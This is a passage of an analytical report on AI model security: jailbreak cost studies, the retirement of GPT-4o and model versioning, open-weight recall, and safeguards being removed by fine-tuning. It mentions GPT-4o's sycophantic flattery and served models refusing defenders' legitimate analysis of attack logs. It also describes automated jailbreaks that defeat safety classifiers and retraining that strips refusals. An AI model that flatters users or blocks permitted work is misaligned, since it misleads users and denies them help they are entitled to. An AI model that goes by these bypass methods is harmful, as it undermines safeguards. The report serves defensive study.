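The fortyfold increase in six months is limited evidence of rapid progress because it comes from two models and from one of the most heavily defended subjects. In the December 2025 talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who leads the institute's red team (the staff who attack models to test them), contrasted jailbreak times of about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. More capable models were not much harder to break, as capability accounted for only about 10 per cent of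 the variation in how well models resisted attack. The institute attributes the gains mainly to the effort companies put into their defences.

Later tests do not continue the upward trend. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the American think tank CNAS, reports that in April 2026 the institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes what seems to be the same test, in which the model gave hacking tips. The seven-hour figure was for biology, so the two times don't show that defences got worse, but a skilled team could still break a leading model within a working day.

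Automation makes hours of expert labour a less reliable measure of a safeguard's strength. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated attack that needs to know only whether the system has blocked each attempt. According to the institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, the attack defeated Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers for about 330 dollars in running costs, and a filter on OpenAI's GPT-5 for about 210 dollars. People had spent more than 3,700 hours attacking Anthropic's system and had fully succeeded only once.

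The low price excludes most of the work, since the institute took months to develop the method and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with help. The attack on Anthropic's classifiers also took about 660,000 queries, from accounts that the companies had agreed not to ban. They would probably have banned an ordinary account before it sent that many. The institute therefore recommends looking for suspicious patterns across many requests as well as checking each one. This requires seeing the traffic, so it can help protect served models but not open-weight ones, whose users can also switch off any filter.

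FAR.AI's figures for July 2026 instead measure the cost of finding a universal jailbreak by trying random combinations of known tricks. Timm and colleagues took 67 tricks and tested 1,000 random combinations of them, plus 500 chosen by experts.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by experts | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
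| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than about $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than about $14,000 |

The 14,000-dollar figure comes from *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) and is a minimum for this method only. The study left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, including the one the institute had announced in February. That explains how the institute could break GPT-5.5 within six hours when none of FAR.AI's 1,500 combinations produced a universal jailbreak for it.

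The gap between the models also changes how to read the prediction that many systems would stay vulnerable. Timm and colleagues argue that Grok and Gemini could have resisted these attacks if xAI and Google had used methods that other companies already use and have described publicly. Other vulnerabilities may be impossible to remove from any language model.

### What a rising cost of attack can achieve

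A defence can be useful even if someone can always break it. Suppose an attack costs C to develop, stops working after T days, and is worth v a day to the attacker. The attack is profitable only if vT exceeds C. Better filters raise C, and central updating lowers T because the provider can block the attack for everyone as soon as it has a fix. An attacker who spent weeks developing an exploit for Adobe Reader could expect to use it on unpatched machines for months, whereas a jailbreak for a served model may stop working the week the provider learns of it. The next jailbreak will cost less to develop if it can reuse the same idea, so a fix that blocks only one prompt adds little to C.

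This reasoning applies best to attackers who need repeated access, such as criminals who use a model to run scams. It is much less reassuring when a single answer could help somebody make a weapon, because the attacker needs the jailbreak to work only once.

T also depends on how soon the provider learns of the attack. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) say in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell them. Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined 264 AI vendors in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* and found that 36 per cent offered no channel for reporting vulnerabilities and only 18 per cent explicitly mentioned AI-specific risks. Some of the largest companies do more. OpenAI and Anthropic pay outsiders for reports, a practice that the NCSC and the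 UK AI Security Institute have supported, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. Anthropic also had the UK institute and its US counterpart test several versions of its classifiers before release.

A provider that has no fix that satisfies everyone can still withdraw the model, which stops a jailbreak completely but also ends all legitimate use. Anthropic set the filters on Claude Fable 5 so cautiously that it expected them to block some harmless requests. In June 2026, within days of the model's release, researchers at Amazon and other companies reportedly still got it to give information useful for cyberattacks. Anthropic called this a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak, and did not immediately fix it or disable the model. CNAS reports that the US Commerce Department then barred all foreign nationals from using Fable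 5, and Anthropic cut off public access altogether.

Stronger defences at one company do not prevent misuse of another company's model. Timm and colleagues point out that someone refused by one model can try another, which in July 2026 might cost 58 dollars to break. The UK AI Security Institute expects the cost of building a model with any given ability to keep falling, so that more developers, some with weaker safeguards, will be able to offer it. The Institute sees strong safeguards on the leading models mainly as a way to give governments and others time to prepare before the same ability becomes cheap and widely available.

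## GPT-4o's retirement and the old model versions that stay in use

A provider that fixes the newest version of its model may still be serving older versions without the fix. In August 2025, OpenAI tried to move ChatGPT's users off GPT-4o all at once, but brought it back within days. Businesses that used GPT-4o through the API kept it much longer. Served models therefore have something like an installed base. The old versions run on the provider's machines, but customers strongly influence how long they stay there.

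### Removal, return and retirement

OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on Thursday 7 August 2025. Users complained, and over the weekend OpenAI let Plus subscribers return to the old model. Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism* quotes Altman admitting that the company had underestimated how much people cared about some of GPT-4o's qualities, even though GPT-5 performed better in most ways. He announced a fuller return the following Tuesday, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025). All paying users could then select GPT-4o without first changing a setting, and VentureBeat reported that Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

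On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and it removed the model fifteen days later, on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) said it had earlier restored GPT-4o because some subscribers needed more time to move their work elsewhere and preferred the model's warmth. Since then, it had changed the personality of its newer models and added controls for warmth and enthusiasm. Only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

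That share probably understates how many people wanted the model, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying users. Even 0.1 per cent of every 100 million daily ChatGPT users is 100,000 people. OpenAI had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because of sycophancy, but the retirement announcement does not mention that problem, so the retirement is not evidence that the company still considered the model unsafe.

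Most ChatGPT users lost GPT-4o in February 2026, but businesses and universities could use it in custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT that a customer sets up for a particular task) until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Two versions of GPT-4o from 2024 are still available through the API, and OpenAI plans to shut them down on 14 January 2027.

### Why businesses pin a version

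A program that uses a served model names the model in every request. If the name includes a date, as in gpt-4o-2024-08-06, the program gets the same version each time, which developers call a dated snapshot. Providers also offer names that always lead to a recent version. Google pointed the name gemini-flash-latest at a preview of Gemini 3 Flash in January 2026 and at Gemini 3.5 Flash in May. A business that uses such a name gets each update automatically, much as Chrome's users do, but an update may suddenly change how its product behaves.

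A model that is better overall may be worse at the one task a business needs. In *Migrate from Gemini 3 Pro Preview to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a developer complained that only a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite could reliably do a certain task in their app, and wrote that Gemini 3 Flash made things up 90 per cent of the time on the same task. Google shut down the preview on 31 March 2026, after three weeks' notice. This is one person's account of one task, but an update that improves most of a model's answers can make a few worse, and Google cannot test every customer's task.

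Pinning can also protect a customer from new faults. An application pinned to either 2024 version of GPT-4o would not have received the April 2025 update that made the model sycophantic.

However, a model can start behaving differently even if its name and weights stay the same. In January 2026, OpenAI accidentally reduced the time GPT-5.2 spent thinking on ChatGPT's "Extended" setting, according to its *Model Release Notes*. The company restored the setting on 4 February, more than three weeks later.

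Providers also need old versions so that they can roll back faulty updates. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a new snapshot of its model o4-mini less than a week after deploying it. The snapshot was meant to improve the length of the model's answers, but automated monitoring had detected an increase in flagged content. Such monitoring might not have caught the flattery in April, which did not involve obviously forbidden content.

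### How long old versions stay available

Providers announce in advance when they will retire a version, so that customers can test a replacement. They promise different amounts of notice and differ in how they handle programs that still request the old version after it is retired.

| Provider | Minimum notice it states | Recent example | Notice in that example | Later requests for the old version |
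|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months for most models, 3 months for specialised ones, possibly 2 weeks for previews | GPT-4o, versions of August and November 2024 | 92 days | Fail |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60 days | Fail |
| Google, Gemini API | None in its release notes | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29 days | Go to a newer model |

These periods apply to the API. People who use a chatbot directly may get less warning, as GPT-4o's users did. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove two more models from ChatGPT, with 90 days' notice for o3 and only 30 for GPT-4.5.

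The GPT-4o version of 6 August 2024 shows how long a superseded model can remain available. The next dated version followed on 20 November 2024, and GPT-5 in August 2025. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut the old version down in January. If it does, the version will have been available for almost 26 months after its first successor and 17 months after GPT-5. Some servers kept the phf flaw for about as long after a fix existed. But OpenAI can see which customers still use the old version, email them, and turn it off on a date it chooses, which nobody could do for phf.

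OpenAI gave GPT-4o's API customers three months' notice, although it promises at least six for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires a faster retirement. It does not explain the shorter notice. GPT-5's API customers got the full six months. OpenAI also says some developers may be able to keep using a model after its shutdown date by arranging dedicated capacity.

Anthropic's *Model deprecations* divides the end of a model's life into stages. A "legacy" model still works but no longer receives updates. Once Anthropic "deprecates" the model, it sets a retirement date and recommends a replacement. Customers who pin an old Claude model may therefore stop getting improvements well before they have to switch.

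Google treats old versions differently in its two services for developers. Google Cloud sets a model's retirement date once the next stable version is out, blocks new customers a month before that date, and typically returns an error to requests for the model afterwards. In the Gemini API, Google has begun sending requests for retired models to a newer model instead. On 18 September 2026, it told developers that Gemini 2.5 Pro was not deprecated and would be available until further notice. On 2 November it deprecated the model, and from 1 December it sent requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which collects Google's announcements.

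Gemini 4 Argon will have an even shorter life. Google made it generally available on 13 October and plans to redirect its users to Gemini 4 Carbon from 15 December, nine weeks later, so pinning it is of little use. Redirecting keeps most products running, whereas products that use a retired OpenAI or Anthropic model fail until somebody changes the model name in the program. But the failure alerts the owner to the change. After a redirect, an owner who missed Google's announcement may first notice the change through a higher bill or a customer's complaint.

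### Copies that the developer cannot update alone

Anthropic's retirement dates apply only to the platforms it operates, including some inside other companies' clouds. Amazon sets its own schedule for Bedrock, its service offering many companies' models, and Google does the same for the Claude models it manages on its cloud. Anthropic will retire Claude Opus 4.5 from its own platforms on 22 January 2027, but a business that gets the model from Amazon has to look up Amazon's date. Such a business moves to a corrected version only after Anthropic supplies it, Amazon offers it, and the business selects it.

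On an isolated network, the customer does nearly all of this work. Organisations with secret or sensitive data may run a model on machines with no internet connection, where the developer cannot send updates or see how the model behaves. The customer's staff must obtain the new weights, carry them in, test them and load them. Isolation also keeps most outside attackers away, so a jailbreak that would be urgent on a public service may matter less there, but isolation does nothing to prevent an alignment failure.

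The maker of an operating system or app can usually update a model that runs on a phone or laptop automatically, much as Google updates Chrome. As with Chrome, some copies don't get the update, such as those on unsupported devices. The device also needs enough free storage, since a model's file may be far larger than a browser update.

Even when a model runs centrally, the customer may have to install the program that connects to it. CodeMender, a Google tool that finds and repairs vulnerabilities in a customer's code, uses Gemini models on Google's servers but also includes a program on the customer's machine. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* for 16 November 2026 list a fix for that program, which could previously send login tokens to non-Google addresses. Google could change the models for everybody that day, but the fix protects only customers who install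 the new version.

### What remains after a model is corrected

Correcting a model does not change the code it has already written. In October 2026, for example, Google stopped CodeMender from altering files that control how a project is built and checked, unless they were part of the vulnerability it was repairing. The change applies to future repairs, so if an earlier repair had weakened one of those checks, the weakness would still be in the customer's code, and the customer would have to find it. Google does not report that this happened to anyone.

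Agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps, may also store memories. Google's Memory Bank keeps an agent's memories separately from the model, so they remain when the model changes. If an agent is deceived into recording that a certain supplier's invoices need no approval, a corrected model that reads this memory may continue to pay the supplier. Memory Bank lets customers set an expiry date for memories, see how each has changed, and edit or delete them, but somebody has to realise that a memory is false before they can correct it.

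Similarly, when OpenAI retired GPT-4o, it let people continue their old ChatGPT conversations with newer models. A new model may then read pages of GPT-4o's advice before it answers. If GPT-4o had praised a bad business plan, the new model could disagree, but the praise would already be part of the conversation. Anthropic advises people who are attached to a retiring Claude model to let the new one search their past chats, because this helps it adapt to their preferences. Searching those chats could also lead the new model to copy the old one's bad habits.

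A model's output can also become training data for later models, which may then learn its faults. Anthropic, for instance, trains the classifiers that guard Claude on examples written by a language model. If that model consistently left out some kind of dangerous request, the classifiers might miss such requests even after Anthropic had retired the model, though this is hypothetical. A developer can discard examples from a model it knows to be faulty, but text copied from the web often carries no sign of which model wrote it.

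GPT-4o also influenced its successors through its users, and this influence is better documented. OpenAI says that feedback from people who wanted GPT-4o back "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI may have kept GPT-4o's warmth without its flattery, but the people who asked for the model's return had formed their preferences partly by talking to it.

### Stability and forced updates

VentureBeat reports that Terre, a critic of GPT-4o, saw the campaign to save the model as evidence of what was wrong with it. He argued that training had made it so good at pleasing people that they resisted its retirement. This may be true of some users, but people also protest when a company discontinues a tool they rely on. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o as It Consolidates ChatGPT Models* reports that the campaign, known as #keep4o, also raised concerns about accessibility.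 The protests alone cannot show whether GPT-4o served these people well. Testing how often it agreed with their false beliefs would be more informative.

Researchers have a different reason to want old versions. If a provider retires a model after a team publishes a finding about it, nobody else can repeat the experiment. Anthropic acknowledges that retiring models disrupts ongoing studies and comparisons between models. It has promised to preserve the weights of its old models and hopes to make them publicly available again at some point. In the meantime, a provider could give researchers access to a retired model without offering it to everyone else.

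The security case for forced updates is that attackers can choose which version to attack. If a provider trains its newest model to resist a jailbreak but still sells the old one, anyone who wants a forbidden answer can use the jailbreak on the old model. Moving most traffic to the new model extends the fix to most ordinary use, but it doesn't stop an attacker who can still choose the old one.

Closing old versions to new customers would make it harder for attackers to use them, and existing products would keep working. An attacker could still take over an existing customer's account. Google closed the Gemini 2.5 models to new customers in September 2026, although its stated reason was to keep enough computing capacity for everyone. Providers can also put new filters around old models. A classifier that reads only requests and answers could work with several versions, but Anthropic's least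 compute-intensive check uses numbers from inside the model and would have to be adapted to each version.

Providers usually retire models more because of cost and convenience than because of danger. Anthropic says it retires models to free capacity for new ones. OpenAI told developers in an email about retirements in 2026 that it wanted to improve reliability and make choosing a model simpler, according to *Deprecation notice*, a post on its forum that reproduces the email. A model that is cheap to run and still earns money could therefore stay available for years, even if a newer one is safer. Some customers also have contracts or products that depend on such a model. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* says that organisations whose work relies on older models can turn some of them back on for a limited period.

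## Stable Diffusion 1.5, gpt-oss and the recall of open weights

OpenAI can shut down an old version of GPT-4o on a date it chooses, but a company that has published a model's weights can remove only its own download page, not the copies that people already have. In 2024, a company took down the main page for Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular open-weight image generator, eight months after researchers reported images of child sexual abuse in its training data.

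### The removal of Stable Diffusion 1.5

Stable Diffusion was trained on LAION-5B, a public dataset that pairs more than five billion images with text. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* reported that the dataset included known child abuse images. According to 404 Media, the Stanford researchers had found more than 3,000 suspected cases, and outside checks had confirmed about a third. Even 3,000 images would be fewer than one in a million of the dataset's entries, so it is hard to tell how much they affected what the model could generate.

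LAION, the organisation behind the dataset, took it offline and published a cleaned version in 2024. Cleaning the data did not change models already trained on it. David Thiel, who wrote the Stanford report, therefore wanted websites to withdraw the older Stable Diffusion model too. "Legitimate platforms can stop offering versions of it for download," he said, according to Fortune (2023).

The model was still easy to find in August 2024 on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. Then Runway, the New York company that had published it there, removed it. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* quotes Runway as calling this a "planned deprecation" of research models it no longer actively maintained. That explanation is unrelated to abuse images, so it is unclear whether the Stanford findings influenced the decision.

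Copies stayed online. One Hugging Face user offers a mirror of Runway's page, titled *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*, and another uploaded an archive copy, *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, after the original disappeared. Replicate, which runs models for paying customers, lists a version at about five cents a run. Runway's decision may have put off some casual users, but anyone who wanted the model could still get it.

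People also adapt image generators to particular subjects and share the adapted models. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) counted more than 34,000 such variants on the website Civitai that were labelled as generating a celebrity, though some seemed to depict private individuals. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times. Nearly half of the uploaders had shared only one variant, and one user had shared 975. Almost 2,400 new variants appeared in December 2024, months after Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5. The study links this growth to the release of Flux, a newer image model, so many of the variants were probably not based on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Withdrawing one old model, even completely, would not have stopped people from making such images with another.

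### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss before release

Before releasing gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight language models, in August 2025, OpenAI assumed that others would alter the models and that it would have no good way to intervene afterwards. Developers of open-weight models had usually tested whether the released version of a model refused dangerous requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025) instead tested how dangerous somebody could make the larger gpt-oss model by training it further.

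OpenAI's researchers imagined a skilled attacker who could spend at least a million dollars on computing but could not build a comparable model from scratch. Playing this attacker, they used the company's own training tools to make a version of gpt-oss that no longer refused requests. They then trained one version to be as good as possible at biology and another at hacking. The hacking version practised on 264 puzzles from competitions in which contestants break into deliberately weak programs.

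According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company wanted to know whether an attacker could raise the model to what OpenAI calls "High" capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. It also wanted to know whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. OpenAI had judged its served model o3 to be below High, so o3 was a useful comparison for the first question.

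| Test of the altered gpt-oss | Compared with o3 | Compared with other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, four tests run by OpenAI | One point better on one test, worse on the others | Level or slightly ahead on three, clearly ahead on one |
| Biology, four tests run with the non-profit SecureBio | About equal overall | About 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek R1 |
| Professional hacking puzzles | Worse | Not compared |
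| Break-ins to simulated networks | Both failed every task unless given hints | Not compared |

The biology scores rose mainly because the altered model stopped refusing and could search the web. Neither change helped much with hacking, because the original model had never refused those tasks and web searches rarely turned up anything useful. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve three-quarters of them. An attacker could make that many attempts to find flaws in a private copy of a program, but probably not to break into a live system unnoticed.

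OpenAI's internal safety advisers concluded that the altered model did not reach High capability in either field, and the company released gpt-oss. The test may have underestimated what a determined attacker could do, because the training sets were fairly small, the model had only simple tools, and the team did not try to restore the biology texts that OpenAI had removed from the original training data. The test probably also exaggerated gpt-oss's lead over other open-weight models, because the team did not give those models the same extra training.

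The second question, about how much gpt-oss would add to existing open-weight models, can also make a series of releases look safer than it is. Suppose each new open-weight model scores three points higher than the best earlier one, and every developer considers three points too little to matter. After ten releases, the best score has risen by 30 points. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend that developers consider a model's absolute level of danger as well as what it adds.

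The results also describe what people could do with gpt-oss in 2025, and better training methods and tools may get more out of the same weights later. OpenAI could repeat the test on gpt-oss, but unlike the provider of a served model, it could do little if the model failed. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that by March 2026, people were downloading the larger model from Hugging Face more than three million times a month.

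People who hold a model's weights can train its safeguards away. The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* reports that researchers led by the university and FAR.AI bypassed the safeguards of all 21 leading open-weight models they tested. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without safeguards have appeared since its release. Casper's *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* puts the number of such versions across all open-weight models at about 7,000. OpenAI had expected people to make these versions of gpt-oss, so their existence does not show that its decision to release the model was wrong. It would be evidence of a mistake if one of them turned out to help people cause the kinds of severe harm that OpenAI had tested for.

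### Why open weights are harder to fix than unpatched software

Each holder of a flawed open-weight model decides whether to switch to a better version, just as each server owner decided whether to install the fix for Heartbleed. But the model's developer has no update channel like Chrome's, and it usually can't find the copies, because nobody can scan laptops for a model file the way researchers scanned for vulnerable servers.

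Holders also have different motives for updating. The owner of a vulnerable server usually wants the fix, because an attacker might steal the owner's data. A business that builds a customer service assistant on an open-weight model is in the same position, and will probably switch to a version that resists prompt injection after testing it. But someone who uses a model to make abusive images wants to keep the version that makes them, and no warning or easier installer will persuade that person to switch. The provider of a served model can move such users to the new version even if they object.

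Once the weights are public, the developer can still set conditions in a licence. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that Meta's licence for its open-weight models prohibited military use, but Chinese organisations allegedly used them for military purposes. A court might enforce a licence against a company with a known address, but a licence is far less useful against an anonymous user or a foreign army.

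### What derived models inherit

Developers often build a model by fine-tuning an existing one (training it further for a particular purpose), so one flawed model can affect many others. *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (2025) traced these relationships among 109,211 models and found that 98,436 of them, about 90 per cent, derived from just 161 others. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) examined 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found that related models resemble each other. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that 7 per cent of downloads were of models that had been through at least two rounds of alteration.

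Correcting the original model does not correct its descendants. A camera maker can put a corrected version of OpenSSL into its product, but the developer of a derived model has changed many of the same weights that a fix to the original would change. To benefit from the fix, the developer will often have to repeat the fine-tuning on the corrected original and test the result again. Developers who have moved on to other projects may never do so.

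*Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) followed 16,977 models on Hugging Face that a public security database had flagged. Many were flagged because their file format can carry hidden commands that run when somebody loads the model. Others were flagged for hidden changes to the model's structure or for unsafe operations that run while it is in use. Despite the warnings, 3,757 of the models, about 22 per cent, appeared in the code of at least one public project. The paper also found 419 fine-tuned descendants and more than 1,200 applications on Hugging Face that referred to flagged models.

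One of the flagged models, a sentiment classifier, had more than 655,000 downloads. Developers had fine-tuned 24 other models from it, some of which used the same unsafe file format. A flag means only that a scanner found something suspicious, and a program that mentions a model may never load it. Nguyen and colleagues found no sign in the recurring code patterns they examined that developers had checked where a model came from or made it safe before using it.

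These flaws are closer to ordinary software vulnerabilities than to flaws in a model's learned behaviour, and converting a file to a safer format can remove some of them. Behavioural flaws can also pass to derived models. *One Leak Away* (2025) found that fine-tuned language models inherit weaknesses to jailbreaks from their parent models. Safeguards pass on less reliably. Fine-tuning a model even for a harmless purpose can weaken its safety training, and the usual tests may not reveal the change, according to Özcan and colleagues. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that a safety test covers only the model that was tested, and that nothing ensures anyone tests its descendants before people use them.

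Many developers don't know a model's full ancestry, so they may not realise that a warning about another model also applies to theirs. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse*, surveyed 50 people who publish language models and 95 who build them into software. Only 28 per cent of the publishers and 31 per cent of the software developers traced a model's origins further back than its immediate parent. About one in twenty of the people invited took part, so the true shares could be quite different. Those who tried to trace a model sometimes found that its publisher had not documented what it was based on.

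### Safeguards meant to survive alteration

If developers can't repair a model after release, they can try to build safeguards that are hard to remove. The usual safety training teaches a model to refuse to share dangerous knowledge, but the knowledge remains in the weights. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent the model from learning it at all by filtering the training data.

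The researchers compiled a list of terms from texts on potentially dangerous biology and flagged every document that contained at least two of them. In the strictest version, they removed all the flagged documents, about 8 per cent of those in the main stage of training. In a milder version, for part of the data, they used a small classifier to identify flagged documents that seemed harmless and kept those. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed to train the models. The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion weights each, some on filtered data and others on unfiltered data, and then attacked them by training them on the biology missing from the filtered data.

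The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, on about 300 million tokens of text. Safeguards added after a model has learned dangerous material usually fail within a few hundred steps. The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered ones on subjects other than biology. The team measured biological knowledge with a multiple-choice test, but found that always choosing the longest of the four answers would get 46 per cent of the questions right, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. They therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also used a version of the test that did not show the options together.

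The researchers admit that 10,000 steps is not much training for someone with the equipment and skills. They suggest that attackers may find it harder to get good training material. The biology texts in their attack came from a research project that had spent more than $200,000 on its datasets and tests. Their models were also much weaker than leading ones, and the questions tested factual knowledge, which is only part of what someone would need to make a weapon.

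Filtering doesn't help if the user supplies the missing information. When the researchers gave a filtered model a relevant passage, it could answer questions about the passage. They reduced this problem by adding circuit breaking, training that disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous topics. But none of their defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and gave it the relevant text.

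OpenAI had less success with filtering. It roughly halved some of the biological data in gpt-oss's training, but Wallace and colleagues found that the model's knowledge of biology was about what they would have expected without the reduction. The remaining half may have been enough to learn from. Casper and colleagues conclude that the details of filtering matter, and that developers rarely publish enough of them for others to compare methods.

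"Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management" lists 16 such problems. Some concern filtering dangerous material out of training data. Researchers do not know how well this works in many languages, with images, or for larger models that may learn the same facts from fewer examples. A model might also work out dangerous knowledge from harmless documents. In some fields, such as computer security, the same knowledge is useful for attack and defence, so filtering may weaken a model at both. Other problems include how to train models to resist alteration, how to test altered models, how to trace a model's use after release and how to release it in stages. A staged release would let a developer watch how people use the model through an API, while it could still withdraw it, before publishing the weights.

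The UK AI Security Institute considers filtering training data one of the two most important techniques for open-weight models. The other is an audit by people with full access to the model, which can inform the decision whether to release it. Casper and colleagues expect that even good safeguards can only make harmful retraining more laborious, because enough retraining will undo any of them.

Filtering seems to work better on knowledge than on tendencies. For instance, removing toxic text from the training data does not reliably make a model harder to turn toxic. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because a model needs specific facts to explain a laboratory method, and relatively few documents contain them, whereas it needs no precise knowledge to be rude or to comply with a harmful request. If they are right, filtering is more promising against misuse than against alignment failures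 such as GPT-4o's flattery, since a model could learn from almost any kind of text to agree with people.

### The 2026 dispute over open weights

In July 2026, the arrival of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that came close to the best American ones, led to a dispute over whether governments should restrict such models. Some US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models. Twenty-five companies and organisations, including Meta, Microsoft and Hugging Face, defended open weights on 24 July in Nvidia's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). A later copy from Microsoft has more than 200 signatories, including OpenAI, Google and Amazon.

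The signatories argue that open-weight models let universities and small companies use advanced AI without paying for the most expensive services, and let customers control their data and avoid depending on one supplier. They concede that a developer cannot control released weights and that altered versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they believe that more people can find and fix flaws when anyone can examine a model. They also warn that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. The stolen key that opened accounts across Exchange Online was such a failure in ordinary hosted software.

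Anthropic did not sign. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) calls it the most prominent company to stay out. In Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models*, published on 27 July, Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated a ban and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities were "a public good". He argued that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would do little to prevent misuse, because terrorists and criminals are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

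Amodei agreed with the letter about competition and access, but doubted that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers. He wanted mandatory tests for dangerous abilities and alignment problems before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from universities and start-ups, would be exempt. He acknowledged that the tests would work only if they were worldwide, and thought China might cooperate because it also has reason to fear biological weapons.

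Both sides have commercial interests. Nvidia sells the processors that people use to run open-weight models, and critics accused Anthropic of trying to protect its closed models from competition. But self-interest does not fully explain the division, since OpenAI and Google signed the letter even though they also sell access to closed models.

Özcan and colleagues had proposed something similar to Amodei's tests a year earlier. They would let developers publish weights only with credible evidence that the risks are under control, and allow more limited access to models that do not qualify. At present, a company may decide that a model is too dangerous to publish while a competitor publishes an equally capable one with little testing. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in its reply to Anthropic, objects that restrictions may favour large AI companies and will not keep advanced abilities from sophisticated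 attackers. It would regulate models according to their abilities and risks, not simply because they are open.

Another proposal is export controls, which can apply to weights or to the chips needed to train a model. Controls on weights achieve little once anyone can download them. In January 2025, the Biden administration published a rule that would have restricted exports of some closed models' weights but exempted published weights, according to *The open-weight paradox*. Amodei instead favours limiting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and stopping Chinese companies from training models on the outputs of American ones at industrial scale. These measures would take effect before a model exists, while a government can still influence what its developer can build, but would not affect models that are already public. Amodei supports them mainly to keep authoritarian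 governments from gaining a military advantage.

### Users' own repairs

Supporters of open weights can reply that a lack of central updates matters less if users can repair models themselves. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) describes a safety patch that people can add to a fine-tuned open-weight model without retraining it, much as David Sacerdote repaired a mail server he had not written. Users of a served model have to wait for the provider to fix it. Microsoft, for example, took about four months to fix EchoLeak.

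Open weights can also help defenders when served models refuse their requests. When Hugging Face investigated an attack on its systems in 2026, it first tried served models, but their safeguards blocked its requests because the logs contained real attack commands. According to Willison, its staff then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on their own machines, which helped them work out what had happened. A provider could reduce this problem by giving verified defenders a less restricted model, but the defenders would need access before an emergency.

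Such repairs help people who want a safer or more useful model, but they spread as unevenly as any other patch that users must install themselves.

### Dangers that do not fade with age

An old open-weight model may also become less dangerous as defences improve. Suppose a model can find a certain kind of flaw in software. When it first appears, attackers can use it against programs that nobody has checked for such flaws. A few years later, developers may have used better models to find and fix most of those flaws, so the old model has fewer targets. This process is slower for installed software because it depends on owners installing the fixes.

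Other dangers don't fade this way. If a model could help someone make a pandemic virus, the virus would be just as deadly ten years later unless people had better protection against it. Amodei argues that an attacker might be able to produce such a virus quickly, while developing and distributing a defence would take years even in the best case. A newer model with excellent safeguards would not help, because the attacker could use the old one.

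Stable Diffusion 1.5 illustrates the same problem with an ability that already exists. It is a primitive image generator by 2026 standards, but a fake sexual image of a real child hurts the child no less because newer models make sharper pictures. Better detection can help websites remove such images, but it can't stop people from making them at home.

### Stolen weights

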